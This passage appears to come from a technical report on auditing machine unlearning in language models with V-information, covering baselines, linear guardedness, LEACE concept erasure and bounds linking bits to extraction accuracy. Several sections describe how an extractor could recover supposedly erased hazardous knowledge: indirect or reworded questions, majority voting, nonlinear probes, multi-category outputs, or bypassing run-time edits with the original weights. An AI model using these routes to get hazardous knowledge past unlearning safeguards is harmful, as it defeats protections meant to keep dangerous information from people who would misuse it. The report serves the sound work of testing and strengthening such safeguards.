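Selectivity is best used as a warning. When it is low, a good score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the representation encodes. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property. That inference is too strong for an audit, because the probe may still be getting the answer from the wording of the question.

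### Subtracting what the question gives away

Zhang and colleagues give an example of such a leak in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A language model that saw only the words common to both sentences extracted 0.289 bits about the label, compared with 0.969 bits from the full text. Testing on new facts does not expose this clue, because test questions written in the same style also contain it. Random control labels remove it altogether.

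Hewitt and colleagues deal with this by giving the probe a baseline B, here the text of the question, and measuring what the activations add to it. This is the conditional V-information:

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, X).

In practice the auditor trains two probes. One takes the baseline and the activations side by side as input, and the other takes the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. The result is never negative as long as a probe can ignore either input while using the other.

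The older method probes the activations and the baseline separately and subtracts the baseline's score from the activations' score, which estimates I_V(X → Y) − I_V(B → Y). This difference can disagree with the conditional V-information. Suppose only the wording reveals the answer in half of the questions, and only the activations reveal it in the other half. Each source alone provides 0.5 bits, so the older method returns zero. The baseline alone leaves H_V(Y|B) = 0.5, but a probe with both sources gets every answer right, so H_V(Y|B, X) = 0 and the conditional V-information is 0.5 bits. Hewitt and colleagues used ELMo's input word vectors as the baseline. The older method gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first layer above them and 0.16 for the second, while the conditional values were 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss between the layers therefore concerned facts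 about the word that the baseline already supplied.

The conditional information depends heavily on the baseline. An unrestricted reader could get every answer from the question's text, so the conditional information would be zero for every model. A restricted reader gets less from the text, so the activations can add something. A developer who wants a low number therefore has a reason to choose a strong baseline. Almudévar and Ortega use the same quantity to compare two representations. An auditor could do the same, using the activations of a similar model that never saw the hazardous texts as the baseline.

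Conditional V-information can also be larger than ordinary V-information. Suppose the answer is the product of two random signs, one written in the question and the other present only in the activations. The activations alone are independent of the answer and carry zero bits about it for any family, but a small neural network that also sees the question gets the full bit. This case is extreme because activations normally encode the question too, but an extractor always has the question, so there is no reason to withhold it from the probe. For the same reason, the auditor should report H_V(Y|B, X) next to the difference, since it measures the uncertainty left to someone who has both the question and the model, however well the question alone predicts the answer.

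### Facts the model can work out

None of these remedies deals with answers the model can infer from other facts it knows. Deeb and Roger exclude questions with such answers by definition, and random birthdays exclude them by construction, but hazardous knowledge can include such answers. A model that no longer stores the time between a rocket's launch and its explosion can still work it out if it stores when each event happened. Under Deeb and Roger's criterion, the interval is still in the weights, since a different interval would mean a different time for at least one of the events.

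Whether an audit finds such a fact depends on how the questions are phrased. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested several unlearning methods on a small Llama model, using 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster. One fact is that the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. A direct question names the Challenger and asks for the number of seconds. An indirect question asks how long the flight had lasted at the time of "the disaster of January 1986", so the model must first identify the disaster. After RMU, the model revealed 4% of the facts under direct questions and 80% when indirect questions were also counted. With reverse questions, which state the fact and ask for the event, it revealed all of them. These scores measure the model's outputs, but the choice of X raises the same problem, because activations recorded only on direct questions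 may miss what the model computes on other kinds of question.

Long reasoning makes this harder. The activations for a single question hold only what the model has computed by that point, whereas an extractor can let the model write out many steps and use the result. Roger writes in the post that removing forbidden information cannot prevent a model from rediscovering it, and expects the problem to grow as models become more capable. An auditor could use a baseline model that never learned the subject but reasons equally well. The difference between the two models would then show what the unlearning had left behind, but the extractor could still get everything the baseline model can work out.

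## The linear family, where zero can be proved

In one case, the auditor can find the exact V-information for linear probes instead of only a lower bound. If the yes questions and the no questions have the same average activation, no linear probe can beat a constant forecast, so the V-information is zero. She can check this by comparing the two averages, without training a probe.

### Guardedness

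Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, turned V-information into a condition that activations either meet or fail. A function h that edits activations ε-guards them against a label Y, for a family V, if

I_V(h(X) → Y) < ε.

The auditor's limit of 0.02 bits is this condition with ε = 0.02 and an h that doesn't change the activations. Ravfogel and colleagues also define an empirical version, which replaces the true distribution with a finite dataset, and leave the relation between the two to future work. They warn that a probe can classify every example correctly even when the V-information is almost zero, if its confidence is never much above 50%.

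*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly more general definition, which fixes a family V and a set of loss functions. The activations X guard Y if, for every loss in the set, no other random vector would leave the best predictor in V with a higher expected loss, so no other input would be less useful to V for predicting Y.

X guards Y exactly when no predictor in V beats the best constant forecast. On an input that is always zero, every predictor is constant, so the lowest possible loss is that of the best constant. If X guards Y, the lowest loss on X is at least that high, and it cannot be higher because V contains all the constants. If log loss is the only loss in the set, guarding therefore means that the V-information is exactly zero. The definition of guarding allows no tolerance, but it can cover many losses at once.

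### The equal-means theorem

For linear probes, Belrose and colleagues consider every loss that is a convex function of the probe's scores, such as log loss and squared error. They call the resulting condition linear guardedness and prove that the following statements are equivalent:

- The activations linearly guard the label.
- The mean activation is the same in every class.
- Every coordinate of the activations has zero covariance with the label.

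The proof from equal means to guardedness takes a few lines. For a yes/no label, let the probe's score be b + w·x, and let L(s, y) be the loss of a score s when the answer is y. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. Applying this to the yes questions and the no questions separately gives

E[L(b + w·X, Y)] ≥ Σ_y P(y) · L(b + w·μ_y, y),

where μ_y is the mean activation for answer y. If both means equal μ, the right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that gives every question the score b + w·μ. That predictor is a constant, so it does no better than the best constant, and neither does the probe. The earlier argument about the two random signs and their product was an instance of this. The yes cases (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) average to (0, 0), and so do the no cases.

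For the other direction, suppose that no linear probe beats the best constant under log loss. If a share p of the answers are yes, the best constant forecasts p for every question. Now let the weights move slightly away from zero. The expected loss, in nats, changes at the rate

p(1 − p)(μ_no − μ_yes)

per unit of weight. If this vector were not zero, a small step in the direction μ_yes − μ_no would lower the loss, which contradicts the assumption. So the means are equal. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the same expression is minus the covariance between X and Y, which accounts for the third statement in the list.

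If V-information is zero under log loss, the means must be equal, and linear probes then gain nothing under any other convex loss. An auditor therefore need not worry that an extractor will do better by training linear probes with squared error. The theorem does not cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss.

The theorem requires the class means to be exactly equal, and a small gap between them does not guarantee a small V-information. Suppose an activation is a single number, +1 for yes and −1 for no, except that one question in a million produces 10,000 whatever the answer. These rare values raise the standard deviation to about 10, so the class means, which are 2 apart, differ by only 0.2 standard deviations. But a probe with a weight of 5 and no constant term loses less than 0.05 bits per question on average, so the linear V-information is above 0.95 bits. To turn a small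 gap into a bound, an auditor has to assume something about the tails of the distribution.

The proof also works for a probe that is linear in a fixed list of features computed from the activations, as long as those features have the same means for yes and no. If the list includes the product of the two signs, that product has mean +1 for yes and −1 for no, so the theorem no longer gives zero. The lists get long, though, since a vector of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million squares and pairwise products.

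### Making the means equal

If the means differ, a developer can edit the activations to make them equal. Belrose and colleagues consider affine edits, r(x) = Px + c, where P is a matrix and c a constant vector. If Σ_XY is the covariance between the activations and the label, the covariance after the edit is PΣ_XY, so the edited activations linearly guard the label exactly when PΣ_XY = 0. For a yes/no label, this means P must send the difference between the two class means to zero.

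Many matrices do this, including P = 0, which destroys everything else as well. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the affine edit that meets the condition and changes the activations least, as measured by the expected squared distance between r(X) and X. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean activation and whiten the result, which means multiplying it by W, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ_XX. (If some direction has no variance, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.) Every direction now has variance 1, and the coordinates are uncorrelated with one another.
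2. In these coordinates the covariance with the label is WΣ_XY. Project each vector onto the space that the columns of WΣ_XY span, and subtract this projection.
3. Undo the whitening by multiplying by W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, and add the mean back.

As a single formula, this is

r(x) = x − W⁺ Π W (x − E[X]),

where Π is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XY.

Whitening makes the edit smaller because the condition PΣ_XY = 0 restricts what P deletes, but not where it puts the remainder. If a deleted feature is correlated with one that stays, the eraser can partly rebuild it from the one that stays. Whitened features are uncorrelated, so nothing can be rebuilt and plain deletion is best. Undoing the whitening then restores the part of each original feature that the remaining features predict. Belrose and colleagues prove that the result is optimal for every norm that comes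 from an inner product, including ordinary distance.

### A worked example

Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with activations made up of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The answer Y is +1 (yes) or −1 (no) with equal probability, and so is x₁, independently of Y. The second number is their sum, x₂ = x₁ + Y. A linear probe can recover the answer perfectly as x₂ − x₁, so the V-information is a full bit. The mean activation is (0, 1) for yes and (0, −1) for no.

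The covariance matrix of the activations has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the covariance of the activations with the answer is (0, 1). The whitening matrix W has rows (1.34, −0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89). Multiplying W by (0, 1) gives the direction to delete, (−0.45, 0.89), which has length 1.

| Activation | Answer | Whitened | After deletion | Unwhitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | yes | (0.45, 1.34) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
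| (1, 0) | no | (1.34, −0.45) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | yes | (−1.34, 0.45) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | no | (−0.45, −1.34) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |

LEACE has replaced x₂ with a copy of x₁. Both classes now contain the same two points, so they have the same mean, (0, 0), and the V-information is zero. Each point moved a distance of 1, so the average squared change is 1. An orthogonal projection that set x₂ to zero would also equalize the means, but its average squared change would be 2, because it also removes the part of x₂ that x₁ predicts.

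In this example, no reader can get any information about the answer from the edited activations, but LEACE doesn't guarantee this in general. If the activations are two random signs and the answer is their product, the covariance between the answer and the signs is already zero. LEACE therefore changes nothing, and a small neural network can still read the answer perfectly.

### Proof against search

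Before LEACE, the usual linear erasers searched for directions to remove. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a linear probe, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats until new probes fail. RLACE trains a probe and a projection against each other. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) groups these two as predictive erasers and separates them from LEACE, which works on covariance. The distinction matters because an eraser that stops when a trained probe fails has the same weakness as an auditor who relies on a trained probe.

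Belrose and colleagues compared INLP and LEACE in 2023 on BERT, an early language model. Twenty rounds of INLP aimed at a word's part of speech removed 360 dimensions, but a linear probe still did better than always guessing the most common tag. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions for the same 18 tags. In a separate test on short biographies, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

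A theorem is even more useful to an auditor than to a developer. If the class means are equal, she knows the exact conditional V-entropy H_V(Y|X), which is 1 bit for a balanced set of questions. An extractor who stays within the linear family could not do better with more compute, a better optimizer or longer training.

### Which data the zero applies to

The zero holds for the distribution used to compute the means. If the developer fits LEACE on 1,000 questions, the linear V-information over those questions becomes exactly zero. This need not have anything to do with knowledge, because LEACE would do the same for an answer key made of coin flips.

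He, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear probe trained to the optimum on the data used to fit the eraser outputs a constant, so its AUROC is 0.5 by construction. A developer who reports this figure has checked only the arithmetic. On new questions the means will differ somewhat through sampling error, and the auditor must bound this difference separately.

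Averages over all questions can also hide differences within topics. Suppose half of the questions are about viruses and half about bacteria, and the activation is one number. On virus questions its mean is +1 for yes and −1 for no, and on bacteria questions the signs are reversed. Over all questions, the means for yes and no are both zero, so the theorem gives a V-information of zero and LEACE would leave the activations unchanged. But an extractor knows which topic she is asking about, so she can train a separate linear probe for each.

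He and colleagues prove that if the topic is statistically associated with the answer, the means cannot agree both overall and within each topic unless the edit also removes the linear signal about the topic. Their example is hospital chest X-rays, where the recipient of the activations may learn whether a patient has a collapsed lung but not whether the patient has a chest tube, and the two are strongly associated. After LEACE, chest-tube status remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their variant, TC-LEACE, equalizes the means within each diagnosis and deliberately gives up equality overall. The virology auditor can avoid this conflict because she writes the questions. If she balances yes and no answers within every topic, equal means within topics imply equal means overall, so she can require both.

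### Erasing at every layer

Erasing a label from one layer is not enough if the next layer can make it linearly readable again. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Starting at the first layer, they fit an eraser, edit the activations, pass them to the next layer, and fit a new eraser to its output. They fit the erasers in order because an edit at one layer changes the distribution at all later ones, so erasers fitted separately on the original model could fail when applied together.

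They tested scrubbing in 2023 on seven language models from two families, LLaMA and Pythia, using part-of-speech labels from an automatic tagger. For each family they fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens and measured the models' loss on another 4.2 million. They compared LEACE with deleting a random subspace of the same size, and with SAL (spectral attribute removal), which also equalizes the class means but does not whiten. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. All figures are in bits per byte.

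| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

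Random deletion barely increased the loss, while scrubbing with LEACE more than doubled it for every model. Three of the four Pythia models did worse than the predictor that uses only token frequencies. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. That is probably right, but the size of the effect is uncertain. SAL provides the same linear guarantee but increases the loss much more, which they attribute to collateral damage. LEACE may cause some collateral damage too, and the experiment cannot separate it from the effect of losing part of speech.

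LEACE's projection can lengthen vectors, and at some layers the activations grew during scrubbing until the computation broke down. The fix was to mix LEACE's matrix with SAL's whenever the total variance would otherwise increase. The mixture still guards the label because both matrices send Σ_XY to zero, and so does any weighted average of them.

We can conclude little about hazardous knowledge from these results. Part of speech is about the broadest property text has, and Belrose and colleagues ask for tests on much narrower ones. The guarantee also covers only linear probes on the edited inputs to each layer. The layers are not linear, so they may still use part of speech in a form that the erasers miss. Even a classifier with several output classes, trained on guarded activations, can leak the label through its predictions. The edit happens while the model runs, so an extractor with the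 original weights can skip it.

### Later linear erasers

LEACE changes activations as little as possible, regardless of what they are used for. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds the requirement that the covariance between the activations and a separate task label stay exactly the same. Its eraser, called SPLICE in the paper and SPLINCE in later ones, also has a closed form. The eraser exists as long as the directions to delete and the directions to keep do not overlap after whitening.

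The SPLINCE paper reports an experiment on Llama 2 7B that aimed to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". It measured how much a one-unit rise in the stereotype score or the factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she". The stereotype factor fell from 3.59 to 0.85 with LEACE and 0.79 with SPLINCE. The factual factor fell from 15.71 to 12.14 with LEACE but rose to 24.27 with SPLINCE, so SPLINCE kept the factual signal but also made it much stronger. The paper also reports that SPLINCE sometimes fails at middle layers.

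Holstege and colleagues also prove that if two projections delete the same directions, a new linear probe trained on the edited activations without a penalty on large weights will make the same predictions with either one. The proof assumes that the loss has a unique minimum. The choice between LEACE and SPLINCE therefore doesn't affect such a probe, but it does affect how well the rest of the model works, because the later layers are not retrained.

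### Beyond the means

A more ambitious goal is to make the edited activations fully independent of the label, which requires their whole distribution, not only the mean, to be the same in every class. *MUtE* (2026) states this goal as zero mutual information between the edited activations and the label, and notes that a function that maps every activation to the same point achieves it trivially. A useful method must therefore also preserve something about the activations, and doing both is difficult.

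*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) uses a learned projection to align the class distributions with one another, a method that later papers call LEOPARD. Saillenfest and Lemberger still describe nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses kernels, which measure similarity between activations in a way that captures nonlinear dependence. The resulting optimization problem has no closed-form solution, so Obliviator changes the activations in many small steps, and the paper tracks how much useful information is lost along the way.

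Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, come closest to a theorem. They train an encoder that edits an activation and a decoder that reconstructs the original from the edited version and the label. A penalty discourages dependence between the edited version and the label. If the reconstruction is perfect and the independence is exact, the edited activations carry zero Shannon information about the label and as much about the original as any independent version could. No probe could then extract information about the label. But the proof assumes that everything else in the activation is already independent of the label, and Simai and colleagues say that training is not guaranteed to reach the ideal conditions.

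The Obliviator paper uses trained probes to test whether the method has come close. On BERT activations of the biographies, a classifier predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, which the paper treats as roughly chance, and another predicted profession with about 74%. At the same level of gender accuracy, Obliviator kept 56% on profession, or 61% when it had the profession labels. On activations from a small Llama model, gender accuracy was still around 63%. These results are good by the standards of the field, but they are only lower bounds on the information that remains. The equal-means theorem has no counterpart here that an auditor could check by computing a few averages.

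Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can feasibly protect a label against all nonlinear extractors without damaging the activations, unless they know in detail how the data arose. Their reason is again the encryption problem. An activation could contain the label in encrypted form, and they suspect that removing it cleanly is at least as hard as reading it.

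## What a small number of bits promises about extraction

A regulator who hears "0.02 bits per question" will want to know how often someone with the weights could answer a hazardous question correctly. For yes/no questions, V-information gives an upper bound on that rate if V meets a condition that linear probes do not meet.

### From bits to a success rate

Suppose half of the answers are yes, and an extractor has a rule that guesses yes or no from each activation vector. The rule is right on a share ½ + g of the questions, so a rule that is right 60% of the time has g = 0.1. It gives no probabilities, but the extractor can turn it into a predictor by assigning probability ½ + g to whichever answer the rule guesses. This predictor is the calibrated two-level version of the rule, where "calibrated" means that the forecast probability matches how often the forecast comes true.

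The two-level forecast gives the true answer a probability of ½ + g on a share ½ + g of the questions, and ½ − g on the rest. Its expected loss is therefore

h(½ + g) = −(½ + g) log₂(½ + g) − (½ − g) log₂(½ − g),

which is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + g. If V contains this forecast, H_V(Y|X) is at most h(½ + g). No forecast without input can lose less than 1 bit on balanced questions, so

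I_V(X → Y) ≥ 1 − h(½ + g) ≥ (2/ln 2) g² ≈ 2.885 g².

The second inequality comes from the power series 1 − h(½ + g) = (1/ln 2)(2g² + (4/3)g⁴ + …), in which every term is positive.

If the V-information is 0.01 bits, g is at most √(0.01/2.885) ≈ 0.059, so no rule whose two-level version is in V can be right more than about 55.9% of the time. The same argument works for four equally likely options if the remaining probability is spread evenly over the three options the rule rejects.

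| V-information (bits) | Highest accuracy, yes/no | Highest accuracy, four options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 51.9% | 26.6% |
| 0.01 | 55.9% | 30.2% |
| 0.02 | 58.3% | 32.4% |
| 0.05 | 63.1% | 36.9% |
| 0.1 | 68.4% | 42.1% |

The ceiling on accuracy for yes/no questions can't be lowered, because an extractor can reach it. If the activation copies the answer but flips it 44.1% of the time, the V-information is 0.01 bits and the extractor is right 55.9% of the time.

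Because the bound depends on the square of g, a small number of bits allows more accuracy than it seems to. The 0.01 bits that Zhang and colleagues treat as nothing allow accuracy almost six percentage points above chance. If Deeb and Roger's 31.2% accuracy on unseen birthdays were the true rate, it would correspond to at least 0.014 bits.

The ceiling also covers only one activation vector per question. An extractor can reword a question many times and take a majority vote. If its answers to 101 rewordings were each right 55.9% of the time, with independent errors, the majority would be right about 88% of the time. Errors on rewordings of the same question are surely correlated, so the real gain would be smaller, but the 0.01-bit ceiling does not limit it. To cover this attack, the auditor has to let X contain the activations for several rewordings.

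### When the family cannot express the rule as a forecast

The derivation fails if V doesn't contain the two-level version of a rule, as is the case for log-linear probes. For example, suppose yes and no are equally likely and the activation is a single number. The number is always 0 when the answer is no. When the answer is yes, it is 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. Its mean for yes is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, the same as for no, so by the equal-means theorem the log-linear V-information is exactly zero. Yet the rule "guess yes if the number is above 0.5" gets every no question and 90% of the yes questions right, so its accuracy is 95%.

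A linear probe can implement this rule, but not while giving sensible probabilities. With a weight of 4 and a constant of −2, the score is −2 at 0 and +2 at 1, and the loss is 0.18 bits in both cases. At −9 the score is −38, so the probe gives the wrong answer a probability of almost 1 and loses about 55 bits. These cases make up 5% of the questions and raise the average loss to 2.9 bits, compared with 1 bit for a constant forecast. Smaller weights reduce the loss at −9 but increase it at 0 and 1, and by the theorem no choice of weights does better than the constant forecast.

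If V also contains every threshold rule on the probe's score, with any probability on each side of the threshold, it includes a rule that splits the questions at 0.5. Above 0.5 the answer is always yes, so the loss there is zero. Below 0.5, ten answers out of eleven are no, and forecasting yes with probability 1/11 loses 0.44 bits on average. Since 55% of the questions score below 0.5, H_V(Y|X) falls to 0.24 bits and the V-information rises from zero to about 0.76 bits.

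A family can also fail the condition by limiting its probes' confidence, the case Ravfogel and colleagues warn about. If a linear probe is always right, training would normally scale up its weights until its loss was near zero. But if a cap on the weights keeps every forecast between 49.7% and 50.3%, the V-information cannot exceed 0.009 bits, even if the probe never makes a mistake. Auditors who restrict the weights to prevent overfitting should check how this affects the highest probability their probes can give.

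Overconfident probes cause a similar problem in practice. A probe that is right 80% of the time, always with 99.9% confidence, has an average loss of 1.99 bits, so its estimated V-information is about −1 bit. The same guesses made with 80% confidence yield +0.28 bits. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they trained four language models on SNLI for ten epochs (passes through the data). At the end, estimated V-information was at its lowest for all four, although test accuracy had barely declined. An auditor should therefore compute 1 − h(accuracy) for each probe on held-out questions and explain any reported V-information below that value.

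The simplest remedy is to define V to include the calibrated thresholds from the start. The auditor can then no longer use the equal-means test, because equal means don't limit what a threshold can extract.

### Accuracy, ranking and other losses

If she cares about success rates, she could measure accuracy instead of log loss. Ravfogel and colleagues define an accuracy-based version of V-information, the highest accuracy that V reaches with the input minus the highest it reaches without it. They prove that if this gain is below ε for linear classifiers and the two label values are equally common, then for any linear yes/no classifier trained on the same activations, whatever its task, the share of inputs marked "yes" differs by at most 2ε between the two label groups.

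Accuracy can miss usable information when the answers are unbalanced. Suppose the activations divide the questions into two halves, one with 99% yes answers and the other with 81%. The best guess is yes in both halves, so accuracy stays at 90%, the same as without the activations. The V-information is 0.078 bits, because a forecaster who knows which half a question belongs to can assign yes a probability of 99% or 81% instead of 90%.

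AUROC depends only on how a probe's scores rank the questions. He et al. point out that a linear score can still have a useful AUROC when the class means are equal. In the example with the values 0, 1 and −9, the activation itself has an AUROC of 0.90. If V includes calibrated thresholds, small V-information also limits AUROC. At any threshold, the share of yes questions above it can exceed the share of no questions above it by at most 2g. Averaging over thresholds gives an AUROC of at most ½ + 2g, which is 0.62 for 0.01 bits.

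*Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (Lu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) compared V-information with AUROC on detecting and distinguishing signals in simulated magnetic resonance images. V-information rose and fell with AUROC while the classes were hard to separate, and it kept responding when AUROC was close to its maximum. That is useful for comparing good scanners, but an auditor of an unlearned model works near chance, where AUROC is far from its maximum.

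When V contains every predictor, a general bound covers all of these measures. Suppose the extractor has to make a decision whose best and worst payoffs differ by 1. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by differences in log loss, implies that the activations can raise the expected payoff by at most √(I · ln 2 / 2), where I is the Shannon information in bits. For 0.01 bits this is again 0.059, whether or not the label is balanced. The bound grows in proportion to the gap between the best and worst payoffs, so it guarantees little if one right answer is worth far more than the others.

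### A small average can hide a full leak

Unlearning could work perfectly on an exam of four-option questions except for one question in 1,000, whose answer anyone can read from the activations. That question contributes 2 bits and the others none, so the average is 0.002 bits per question. The model would pass under both the auditor's limit of 0.02 bits and Zhang and colleagues' limit of 0.01 bits.

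For balanced yes/no questions, 0.01 bits could mean that the extractor gets the same faint signal on every question and is right 55.9% of the time, or that it gets the full answer to one question in a hundred and is right 50.5% of the time. If the best predictor in V is calibrated, these are the highest and lowest accuracies possible. The lower limit holds because the predictor's accuracy must exceed one half by at least half the number of bits.

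The case where one question in a hundred leaks completely has the lower accuracy, but it may well be the more dangerous one. The best predictor is nearly certain on the leaked questions and gives 50/50 odds on the rest, so the extractor learns which answers to trust. An extractor who is right 55.9% of the time doesn't know this, and a plan with ten steps would almost certainly contain mistakes.

V-information does limit the number of such answers. Suppose a predictor is right with probability c on a share s of the questions and forecasts 50/50 on the others. Its loss is s·h(c) + (1 − s), so if V contains it, s is at most I_V/(1 − h(c)). With 0.02 bits and 2,000 questions, an extractor could answer at most 40 with certainty, or about 56 with 95% accuracy. Whether that is acceptable depends on which questions they are, which an average over the list does not show.

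### Measuring information question by question

To locate leaks, the auditor can split the average into its parts. Ethayarajh and colleagues define the pointwise V-information of an input x with true answer y as

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y),

where g is the best predictor in V without input and g′ the best with it. PVI is the number of bits by which seeing x reduces the loss on this one question, and its average over the whole distribution is the V-information. The leaked four-option question has a PVI of 2 bits. If the signal is faint but present in every yes/no question, the PVI is 0.16 bits on the 55.9% of questions that the predictor gets right and −0.18 bits on the others. With one full leak in a hundred, it is 1 bit on the leaked questions and zero elsewhere. Both lists average 0.01 bits, but a histogram would separate them immediately.

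A negative PVI means that the predictor would have done better on that question without seeing the input. One cause is a wrong answer key. Ethayarajh and colleagues ranked the test sentences of CoLA, a dataset that labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, by their PVI for the language model BERT. The ten lowest included "Cynthia chewed." (−3.5 bits), which CoLA labels ungrammatical although "chew" can be used without an object. An auditor who finds such values should check the answer key before deciding that the model is confidently mistaken.

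PVI is least reliable when a dataset contains little usable information, which is the condition unlearning is supposed to produce. On SNLI, the PVI values that different language models assigned to the same examples had correlations above 0.80. On CoLA, which contains less usable information, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.65, and Ethayarajh and colleagues expect them to approach zero for a dataset with no usable information. A noisy probe also produces false leaks. If it gives 95% probability to a random answer on every yes/no question, about half of the questions will have a PVI of 0.93 bits and will rank at the top of the list as apparent leaks. The auditor should retrain the probe on different splits and with different wordings, and count a leak only if the same question keeps appearing at the top.

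The opposite error is harder to fix. If one question in 1,000 leaks, a training set of 2,000 contains about two leaked examples, far too few to teach a probe with thousands of weights what a leak looks like. The best predictor in V might decode the leaked answers easily, but the trained probe would treat them like all the others, and their estimated PVI would be near zero. She has a better chance if leaked answers look, in the activations, like answers the model still gives freely on other subjects, because a probe trained on harmless general knowledge could then detect them.

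She also can't get the V-information of a topic by averaging PVI over its questions. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn against this because g′ is the best predictor for the whole distribution, not for the topic. In the earlier example of virus and bacteria questions with opposite signs, every question has a PVI of zero for linear probes, even if a linear probe fitted to either topic alone could extract a lot of information.

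In *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) estimate PVI with less compute by prompting a language model twice instead of training. One prompt has a few solved examples followed by the question, and the other has the same answers but blanks in place of the inputs. The estimate is the difference between the two log-probabilities of the right answer. Estimates from different sets of examples had an average correlation of 0.55, and in 23% of cases the correlation was below 0.3. Lu, Chen and colleagues conclude that the estimates are stable because the averages did not differ significantly between sets, but similar averages don't show that the same questions get the highest estimates. They also caution that a single value matters less than a comparison of several.

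In their experiments, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 classified 72% of CoLA sentences correctly. Its PVI averaged 1.16 bits on those sentences and −7.68 bits on the rest, or about −1.3 bits overall. V-information cannot be negative, so this average describes one overconfident system rather than the best predictor in a family.

### The best predictor and the deployed system

A deployed system can reveal much less than the V-information of its activations. If a chatbot refuses every question about viruses, a probe may still be able to read the answers from its activations. The two systems in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* have equal V-information only because the calculation gives them the same family of predictors. The system that gets half its cases wrong would have zero V-information if its family contained only constant forecasts. A developer who defined V by what the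 product currently does with its activations would certify only the product, not the weights.

The system can also reveal more than the V-information suggests, if it computes something that V cannot. Ravfogel and colleagues show this for systems that pick one of several categories. Log-linear probes cannot predict the product of the two random signs from the earlier example, but a classifier with a linear score for each of four categories can report which combination of signs it received. Anyone who reads the category can then work out the product, so the output reveals the full bit. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that with only two categories, the output leaks no more than the limit on the activations, assuming that all forecasts take one of two fixed values.

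*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* tests whether classifiers trained on BERT activations of short biographies leak gender after RLACE has removed it. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions leaked little. Classifiers trained to leak as much as possible needed only four to eight categories to recover gender almost completely. A language model picks its next token from tens of thousands of candidates, so a limit on linear probes at the last layer does not limit what that token reveals. Earlier work had assumed that the output layer could not bring back an erased label because its scores are linear in the activations. To cover the deployed system, V would have to include all the model's computation after the measured layer, followed by whatever a reader can do with the output.

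## What happens when the family is enlarged

A bound of 0.02 bits applies only to predictors in V, but an extractor may use a predictor outside V. Whether the bound is informative about such extractors depends on how V-information changes when V is replaced by a larger family U that contains it.

Xu and colleagues prove that both V-entropies fall, or at least do not rise, when the family grows:

H_U(Y|∅) ≤ H_V(Y|∅) and H_U(Y|X) ≤ H_V(Y|X).

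Enlarging the set of predictors cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, so neither of the entropies that define V-information can increase. V-information is the entropy without the input minus the entropy with it, so it can rise or fall when both entropies fall. The auditor may therefore report fewer bits for an extractor with more predictors, even though that extractor never does worse.

### A larger family with less information

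Suppose that 90% of the answers are yes and that the activation simply copies the answer, so X = Y. Let V contain every predictor whose forecast of yes is either 0.01 or 0.99. V meets the condition of optional ignorance, since it includes the constant forecasts 0.01 and 0.99. Without the activation, the best it can do is to forecast 0.99 every time, which loses

0.9 × 0.0145 + 0.1 × 6.644 = 0.677 bits.

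With the activation, a predictor in V can always assign the right answer a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.0145 bits. The V-information is therefore 0.663 bits. The Shannon information is only 0.469 bits, the entropy of the answer, so a predictor limited to two forecasts appears to gain more information than an unrestricted one.

Adding every constant predictor to V lowers the loss without the activation to 0.469 bits, because V now includes the predictor that always forecasts 90%. The loss with the activation does not change, so the V-information drops to 0.454 bits. If V then grows to include all predictors, the V-information rises again to the Shannon value.

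| Family | Loss without X | Loss with X | V-information |
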